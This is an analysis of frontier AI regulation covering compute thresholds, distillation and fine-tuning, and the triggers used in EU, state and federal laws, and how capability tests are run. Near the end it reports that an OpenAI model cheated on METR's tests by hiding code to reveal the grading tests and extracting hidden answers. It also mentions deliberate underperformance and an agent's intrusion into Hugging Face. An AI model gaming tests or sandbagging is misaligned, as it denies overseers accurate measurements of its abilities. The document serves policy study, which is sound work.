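Developers also surround models with software that lets them search the web, run code, keep notes and work through a task in many steps. Such software can make a modest model much more useful without further training. It also affects test results. The newsletter Interconnects criticises both CAISI's comparisons and Epoch AI's capabilities index for using simple, standardised setups instead of software such as Claude Code, which developers train their models to use. A test of the bare model can therefore miss abilities that the finished product has. When the product runs on a company's servers, logs of the model's tool use can show what it has been doing.

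Splitting a training run across many sites makes a compute threshold harder to enforce. It doesn't make the model more capable and, if anything, costs more. A developer could split a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run among four cloud companies, and each would see only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the US state threshold. *Beyond Training* warns that if the training method needs little communication between sites, each site's computing and network traffic may look like ordinary non-AI work. The developer would still legally be over the threshold, but officials would only find out by combining records from all four companies, tracing who owns the chips, or hearing from someone on the staff.

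### How much ability is already below the thresholds?

Open-weight models offer some evidence, because outsiders can estimate their training compute more easily. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that two other leading Chinese models of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, used 4.2 and 4.4 × 10²⁴. All three are below the EU threshold. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scores 147. Their margins of error overlap widely, so the two are best treated as tied. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's training compute, which it labels speculative, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 86 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5.

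General efficiency improvements must explain part of that difference, and the estimates can't show whether the Chinese models benefited from the compute used to train a stronger teacher model.

Open-weight models still lag behind the best closed ones, though the size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its index in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

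For cyber abilities alone, AISI found in July 2026 that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on these tasks, but was nearly seven months behind in longer simulated attacks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly smaller. It also cautioned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

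None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, and they conflict on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. They suggest that a regulator who finds a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model has months rather than years before people can download something similar. A model six months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

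### Controls on a model in use

If ability can come from how people use a model, governments could regulate use as well as training. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, reviews twenty ways to do this. Six monitor use, for example by recording tokens or identifying customers. Seven verify what happened, for example by using hardware attestation to confirm which model ran. The other seven enforce limits through means such as output filters, usage caps and the power to cut a customer off.

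Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" mechanisms need two to three years of integration or expansion, "require R&D" mechanisms need perhaps five to ten years, and "speculative" mechanisms have no working version. Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms "currently deployable", two "near-term", two "require R&D" and one "speculative".

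A high rating doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on the mechanism. Reporting of capability tests counts as deployable, for instance, although the reports are unsigned and depend on the developer's honesty. Ansari therefore separately assesses how well each mechanism would hold up against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a state that deploys models itself. Seventeen are inadequate against such a state and three give partial protection. The state can run models on its own chips, where no company's filters or billing records apply. The partial rating for usage caps looks generous. Ansari justifies it on the grounds that a deployer still needs commercial platforms to reach a large market, but a state planning an attack needn't sell anything.

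The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty for readiness and agreed exactly on five, but nobody independently checked the opponent ratings. The evidence comes from documents that four vendors had published by May 2026, which Ansari searched by keyword rather than reading them in full. The finding about states is still persuasive because it follows from who controls the chips. The count of fifteen is less certain because it may change when vendors change their products.

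### Do obligations that follow a model's descendants close the gap?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that several of these paths start from a model that crossed the threshold. A student model needs a good teacher model, and reinforcement learning works best on a strong starting model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that whenever a teacher exceeds the threshold, its student should carry the same obligations, however little compute the student's training used. They would apply this even if the company kept the teacher secret and released only the student.

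The proposal works best when the parent model runs on its developer's servers. The developer can see which accounts fine-tune the model or collect its answers in bulk, write the obligations into its contracts, and give a regulator the list of accounts. The proposal would need to set a minimum amount of borrowing, since almost any model trained on recent web text has learned something from a larger one. The number of descendants could also become a problem, because they could multiply much faster than parents. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of six built Orca, a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. A regulator could give each registered descendant a short test and examine closely only those that come near a capability threshold.

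Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer knows who has them. Officials could require hosting sites to label modified versions and pass on the obligations, but they couldn't see copies that people modify privately. Many strong open models also have no obligations to pass on. Kimi K2.5 is below both the EU and US state thresholds, so a version fine-tuned from it inherits no obligations. If its developer, Moonshot, had distilled it from an American model above the threshold, the obligations would apply in principle, but a regulator would have to prove that it was distilled from that model.

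Stolen weights create a similar problem, since a thief won't register a model derived from them. Investigators can compare a copy's weights with the original's, but only once they have found the copy. Requiring the original developer to guard the weights and report a theft would do more good.

A company that builds on a foreign model may be unable to learn how much compute went into it. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for several of the newest Chinese models. A government could presume that an original model with undisclosed compute is above the threshold. This would press foreign developers to disclose, but it would also burden domestic companies that build on harmless models. A government has even less power over a foreign company that distils a domestic model and never sells the result in that government's market.

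Obligations that carry over to a model's descendants would therefore extend a compute rule mainly to companies that keep records and obey the law. For other models, officials would depend on the evidence in the last column of the table below, and for privately modified copies they would have only tests.

| Path | Training compute counted | What would detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Usually under 1% of the parent's | Logs of hosted fine-tuning; tests of the modified model |
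| Expansion | 24–80% of a run from scratch | Training logs that show the starting weights |
| Distillation | Perhaps a tenth of a comparable run, leaving out the teacher | The teacher's account logs; the student's data records; capability tests |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | None if the rule counts only pre-training; otherwise all of it | Chip records that include post-training; capability tests |
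| More inference compute | None | Usage records on hosted services; tests with a large inference budget |
| Added tools and software | None | Tool-use logs; tests of the complete product |
| Training over many sites | All of it, but split among several records | Combined cloud and chip-ownership records; the developer's logs; staff reports |

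## Which models should be brought under scrutiny?

Legislators have to choose a trigger for a rule to cover a model, meaning a fact about the model or its developer that officials can look up or measure. Current laws and bills use five triggers, and most combine at least two. The five are training compute, tested capability, the developer's revenue or research spending, the number of users, and a regulator's decision to designate a model.

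### What each trigger catches

| Trigger | When it is known | Who can check it | What it misses | Whom it burdens needlessly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | Cloud companies and chip owners | Models that gain their abilities cheaply | Developers of large but mediocre models |
| Tested capability | After training, though developers can partly forecast it | Anyone with access to the model and the skill to test it | Models nobody tests, and abilities the testers fail to bring out | Developers who must pay to show that a model is harmless |
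| Revenue | After sales, often a year late | Auditors and tax authorities | Unreleased models, free models and companies living on investment | Large companies with ordinary products |
| Research spending | As the company spends | Auditors and investors | Small teams that copy others | Companies spending heavily on harmless AI |
| Number of users | After release | The developer, from its account records | Internal models and privately run copies | Developers of popular but weak models |
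| Designation | Whenever the regulator has enough evidence | The regulator, subject to the courts | Models the regulator hasn't heard of | Whoever the regulator misjudges |

The number of users is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, because an attacker counts as only one user. It is more useful for harms that grow with a product's reach, such as a fault that affects millions of people on the same day. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, and legislators add it mainly to spare small companies. Research spending is a better measure, since a developer has to pay for chips and staff before it has a capable model or any paying customers.

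How a law combines its tests can matter as much as the numbers in them. A laboratory might spend $2 billion a year of its investors' money, train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sell nothing. It would be exempt from a rule that applies only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, but covered by one that applies to those with high compute and either high revenue or high spending.

### The EU's presumption

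The EU's AI Act makes capability the legal criterion and treats compute as evidence of it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The company that develops the model and puts it on the market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notice can arrive before the model is finished.

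When it notifies the Commission, the provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can accept or reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

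- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

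The EU rule can therefore exempt a large harmless model and cover a small dangerous one. It may cover fewer small models than it appears to, because the Act measures capability against the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a small model that equals the best of two years ago might not qualify, even if it helps a would-be attacker as much as those models did. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's impact.

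The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to count compute. A provider may estimate it from chip records or from the model's size and the amount of training data, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the 10²⁵ threshold without knowing it. The guidelines also treat 10²³ FLOP of training compute, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, as the sign of a general-purpose model. Providers of such models have lighter duties, mostly concerning documentation and copyright.

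A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The one-third threshold is more than twice the 15 per cent that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, and far above what most fine-tuning uses. The rule spares thousands of small companies from becoming providers, but it also lets a company remove a model's refusals without becoming one.

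### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. A laboratory without customers or high-earning affiliates would have fewer duties.

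Late in the drafting, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening startups, and legislators later raised the figure to meet opponents' concerns. Neither figure has much to do with how dangerous a model is. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, called the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

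SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation, so a developer can't leave the frontier category by showing that its model is harmless, and officials can't add a smaller model by showing that it is dangerous. Instead, the law directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. The legislature would have to enact any changes.

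The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 with California's SB 53 as laws that use the 10²⁶ figure and similar definitions of a large developer. SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature at the time. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The legislature later amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53.

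### The federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, and the pending bills will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The bills' tests for which models are covered vary more than those in the state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's figure of 10²⁶ operations and also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts developers into three tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

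- A frontier developer has trained a model above the compute threshold, or started to.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Only companies in the highest tier must undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. A laboratory without customers would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests to move up. The $50 million revenue requirement is low for a company spending $1 billion, so it would exempt few companies, but those few could be the ones that keep their best models to themselves.

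The bill as introduced lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. This seems inconsistent with the bill's own criteria, under which the official is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. The official could raise a threshold if more large models were harmless, but could not lower it as better algorithms made more small models dangerous.

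The sponsors may stop working together. Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The July thresholds are therefore the only ones in bill text.

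The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers only AI systems developed with compute that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. To be covered, a system must also be offered to others and have earned its company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill is with the Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants a vote before the current Congress ends.

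The amount of compute that a dollar threshold corresponds to changes with prices. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the price of a FLOP halves, $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10²⁶, and a model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁶ would no longer be covered. The Homeland Security Department could correct for this, because it would have to revise the definitions every year and take capabilities into account. Unlike the official in the FRONTIER Act, it could extend coverage as well as narrow it.

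The revenue test causes a delay that would be harder to fix. A system released in March 2027 has no revenue from 2026, so the bill could not cover it until January 2028, when the developer might already have replaced it, unless the department treated successive versions as a single technology. Internal models fall outside the test. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the agent used an unreleased model and that the breach began during a test.

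Anthropic has its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording on overriding state law after safety advocates objected. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as a legislative version of the company's June policy framework. That framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

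If the final bill keeps this test, it will be the only one of the three that fully covers the laboratory without customers. It would also answer much of David Sacks's objection that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden small developers most, since a small developer would meet neither financial condition. But a small company with a dangerous model would have no duties. The framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train. The required compute has been falling so quickly that this might happen within the first year or two of the law.

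### Compute first, then tests

The main argument for starting with compute is that it lets officials act before a dangerous model exists, when they can still ask how the developer will protect the weights and what it plans to test. Many false alarms are also acceptable in a first filter if its consequences are mild. A developer that has to send a notice and run some tests loses little if the model turns out to be harmless.

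SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already partly pair compute rules with capability checks. Compute brings a developer into scope, and the larger developers must then write down the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. But models below the compute threshold get no further review. Legislators who expect later tests to correct the compute threshold's mistakes need to add a way to bring capable models below it into scope, because otherwise the tests can only correct for models it wrongly includes, not those it wrongly excludes. The EU has such a provision, but the US state laws don't.

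### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating large developers instead of individual models. The rules would cover developers that meet a trigger, such as a certain level of total spending on AI research, and would apply to how they conduct their business as a whole.

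This has real advantages. Many of the worst failures could happen inside a company before it releases anything: a spy could steal the weights, an employee could misuse an internal model, or the company could give a poorly understood system too much control over its own research. A rule attached to a released model comes too late for these. A company-level rule also avoids disputes about what counts as one model and which stages of training to include. The FRONTIER Act's definition of development spending, for example, includes training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. A company gains nothing under the spending test by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning. (It does move closer to the threshold by spending more on security, which is a slightly unfortunate incentive.)

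Supporters also see it as a way to protect small companies. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, FRONTIER Act co-sponsor Rep. Scott Franklin praises the bill for leaving startups alone by tying coverage to large research investments.

Company-level rules would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model, because it spends too little to be covered. Supporters can reply that new abilities usually appear first at the biggest spenders, so watching those companies gives society some months to prepare for the copies. That is a fair defence for a government with few expert staff, but it leaves the copies unchecked. Inspectors also can't tell from a company's size which of its dozens of models to test, so a bill that regulates companies still needs some model-level test to direct their work.

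### Capability alone and the circularity objection

If a model's danger comes from its capabilities, those capabilities are the natural trigger for scrutiny. Under a capability rule, equally dangerous models get the same scrutiny, whoever made them, and the rule doesn't go out of date when training methods improve.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, defines its target by capability. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. These are the right kind of criteria, but a model can meet them to different degrees. A coding assistant that saves a researcher an hour accelerates AI research a little. To apply the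 definition, officials would need to decide how much acceleration counts and how to measure it.

The main objection to using capability alone is that it is circular. If the law requires testing only for dangerous models, a developer must test a model to learn whether it has to. A developer that runs no tests can honestly say it didn't know it had a duty, while a more careful competitor that tests early takes on extra obligations. Legislators could avoid this problem by requiring full tests of every model, but that brings back the complaint that thousands of expensive evaluations would fall on startups and academics.

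One option is to screen every model with a cheap test and fully evaluate only those that score well. As an invented example, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of which are dangerous. A $500 screening test flags 9 of the dangerous models and 50 harmless ones. If a full evaluation costs $200,000, evaluating every model would cost $200 million, while screening them all and evaluating the 59 flagged would cost $12.3 million. The saving is large across a wide range of plausible figures. The dangerous model that the screen misses is likely to be unusual, such as a mediocre general model that someone has fine-tuned to be very good at virology, so the screen should include questions on each specific danger as well as general benchmarks.

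Another reply is to require developers to give notice based on how capable they expect a model to be. California tried a version of this in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The forum essay *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the version it reviewed covered a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP if the developer expected it to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. The bill also exempted a model from certain duties if its developer determined that it couldn't cause massive harm, though legislators later removed this exemption. Developers usually have some basis for such forecasts, since they track test scores throughout training and compare their models with competitors' in their advertising. The legal standard should be what a competent developer would have known, so that developers can't avoid the requirement by remaining ignorant.

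Regulators can also test a random sample of the models that no other trigger covers. If they test 5 per cent of such models each year, a developer that releases ten has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent chance of having at least one tested. With a serious penalty for failing to report a dangerous model, this might be enough to make a company screen its own models. Sampling would also let officials estimate how many dangerous models the other triggers miss, which would help them decide whether to lower the compute threshold. But officials can only sample models they know about.

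These replies resolve most of the circularity. A capability trigger is a workable way to bring in models that other triggers miss, provided every developer does some cheap testing. It is a poor sole trigger because a model must exist before it can be tested, and the developer may have been using it internally for months before the results come in.

### Four models under three tests

Four imagined models show how these rules work in practice. Suppose that each is capable enough to give substantial help with a biological weapon.

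The first is a huge model that a company with $20 billion in annual revenue trained from scratch with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells to the public. The second is a distilled model from a company with $30 million in revenue. Training it took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the compute for generating the teacher model's answers. The third is an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a firm of twelve people then fine-tuned on biology papers with 5 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the original compute. The fourth is a model that a company as large as the first trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses only to help its own researchers.

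| Model | EU test | SB 53 test | Capability test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huge pretrained model | Caught, possibly before training ends | Caught once training starts | Caught after training |
| Cheap distilled model | Missed unless the Commission designates it | Missed | Caught if someone tests it |
| Fine-tuned open model | Original caught; the small firm's version brings the firm no new duties | Missed | Caught if someone tests the modified version |
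| Unreleased internal model | Probably missed until release | Caught | Caught only if the tester learns that it exists |

The distilled model exceeds 10²³ FLOP, so the EU would still treat it as an ordinary general-purpose model. Its maker would have to document how it was trained, which could help the Commission notice it. California would not get the same information under SB 53.

For the fine-tuned model, the EU test covers the original developer, who should have considered what others might do with the weights. The twelve-person firm doesn't become a provider, because it used far less than a third of the original compute. SB 53 doesn't cover even the original developer, whose model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that model had used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53 would have covered its developer but still not the firm, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than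 10²⁶ FLOP.

SB 53 is stricter than the EU's AI Act on the internal model, although the EU is usually thought to have the stricter law. The AI Act applies to models on the market, and its recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. Lawyers could argue about whether a model that helps build the company's products is essential to them. SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training, and it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send summaries to the state. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would also cover the internal model's developer, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not.

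No single test catches all four models in time. SB 53's compute test and the capability test would together catch them all, but only if a regulator could require tests of models below 10²⁶ FLOP. The smallest useful change for California would be to add a designation clause like the EU's, with low-cost screening to supply the evidence. The smallest useful change for the EU would be to apply the notification duty to internal models as soon as they cross the compute threshold. The fine-tuned model would still be the hardest to catch under either change, because the firm might share it privately, without a public release that a regulator could notice.

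## How is it decided that a model has reached a capability threshold?

For now, the developer usually decides whether its model has reached a threshold, under a safety framework it wrote itself. Applying a written threshold involves choices that can change the result, so a law that relies on capability thresholds has to settle some of those choices in advance.

### How companies write a threshold

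A usable threshold specifies a harm, who might cause it, and how much the model would have to help. "Enables someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon" includes all three, which are missing from "dangerous in biology." Because the threshold refers to people with basic scientific training, testers should study novices. Because it refers to what the model enables, they should compare novices who use the model with novices who have only textbooks and a search engine.

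The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed cyberattack scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. It then advises them to look for the stages where attackers tend to get stuck, because a model's help matters most there.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each handled cyber ability differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

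- It can find previously unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them (known as zero-day exploits), at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition mentions the attacker's skill, because the model does the work itself. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a model might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates anything. It also calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high.

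Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels" as its thresholds. In the September 2025 wording, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. This definition covers help to human attackers, but it is harder to test because expected harm depends on how many people want to attack and how good the defences are, which no test of the model can measure.

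The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research, but for cyber operations Anthropic committed only to further study. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original scheme matched each capability level with required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Much of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, concerns Risk Reports and how outsiders review them. A Risk Report can discuss cyber risk at length without stating whether a model has reached a fixed capability level.

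OpenAI's Critical level is the easiest of these to check, and Google DeepMind's is closer to what a government cares about. A regulator that wanted comparable findings from all three companies would have to write its own definition. The companies' definitions also change often. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

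The Decoder reported that OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A danger that nobody knows how to measure therefore gets no threshold, although OpenAI may still study it as a research category.

### From a threshold to a set of tests

Nobody can ethically test whether a model would help someone shut down a hospital, so testers choose proxy tasks that need similar skills. For cyber ability, they often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A proxy is useful only if success on it predicts success at the real task, and testers often have little evidence that it does.

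Testers next try to elicit the model's full capabilities. Since fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, they want a version without them. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, received a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software (METR, 2026). Even with such access, a low score doesn't show whether the model was incapable or was underperforming on purpose.

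Testers then compare the score with what people can do. An expert baseline shows whether the model could replace scarce expertise. A novice baseline fits a threshold about novices more closely but takes much longer to collect. Finally, testers add a safety margin, because attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did and the model may improve before the next test. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning" evaluations and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

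### How much computing should a test allow?

A token budget limits how much a model can read, write and reason in one attempt at a task. If the budget is too small, a capable model can look weak because it runs out of tokens before finishing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured this effect by running five tests on six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also analysed AISI's existing results from two cyber tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

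In the five main tests, each model made ten attempts at every task. In half of the attempts, it received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the system had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When its record of the task grew too long, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary. An attempt ended early if the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

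The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the usual maximum to the study's much larger one.

| Test | Usual maximum, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
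| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are uncertain, with margins of about 10 and 11 points. FrontierMath had only 12 problems in this study, so a gain of 11.7 points equals about 1.4 more problems solved. More tokens don't always help. HealthBench scores barely moved with a token budget more than 600 times larger.

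The paper gives no comparable figures for the cyber tests, but on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been too weak to benefit from more tokens, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score. When a model's score is still rising at the token limit, the final score is only a minimum estimate of its ability.

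Newer models solved harder tasks at large budgets, and did so more reliably. A test that keeps the same small budget may therefore increasingly understate progress. Scores also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points when it learned whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Attackers often get this kind of feedback because an exploit either works or fails, so a realistic cyber test should provide it.

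The sensible budget depends on the attacker named in the threshold. A lone amateur might have a few hundred dollars, whereas a state could spend millions. A frontier developer can afford large budgets. Five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks would use at most 17.75 billion tokens and cost about $15,000 at the price AISI reported for long attack attempts with Claude Opus 4.6. Yet 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed didn't state a token limit. A regulator can't compare two scores without knowing their token limits, so the law should require test reports to state them.

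### How far can ability grow between two tests?

A developer that tests only before release may already have used a dangerous model internally for weeks, with too little protection against theft. Tests during training reduce that risk, and developers can use compute to decide when to stop and test again. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy called for a new full assessment once a model had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training compute, or once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

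A model's capabilities can differ greatly from those of a model released a few months earlier. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. If OpenAI had planned to add safeguards once a model reached 50 per cent, GPT-5 would have been far below the threshold and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max far above it. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could be High in cyber ability, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

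Evaluators sometimes try to cover the gap with a forecast. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models spreading by themselves. METR later found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental improvement in line with the trend, but the same model had nearly tripled GPT-5's score on the cyber exercise. METR's forecast may well have been right for the risks it considered, but a developer couldn't have relied on it for cyber ability. Each domain needs its own safety margin, based on the largest jump testers have seen in that domain.

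### One model, three measurements

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do them, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A legislator might want to use this measure as a threshold because it is a single number that is easy to understand.

In June 2026, METR applied the measure to GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

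| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

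If a law set the threshold at 40 hours, Sol would fall below it under METR's usual method and above it under either of the others, and a lawyer could defend any of the three. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the law is about honest software work, but less so for a cyber threshold, because extracting hidden code from a protected environment is itself a cyber skill.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it. A rule that depends on one number would need to fix the scoring method in advance and specify what happens when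 the test fails. The best default is to treat a failed measurement as unresolved and require other evidence, since otherwise a model could pass because it was hard to measure.

### A trial with real novices

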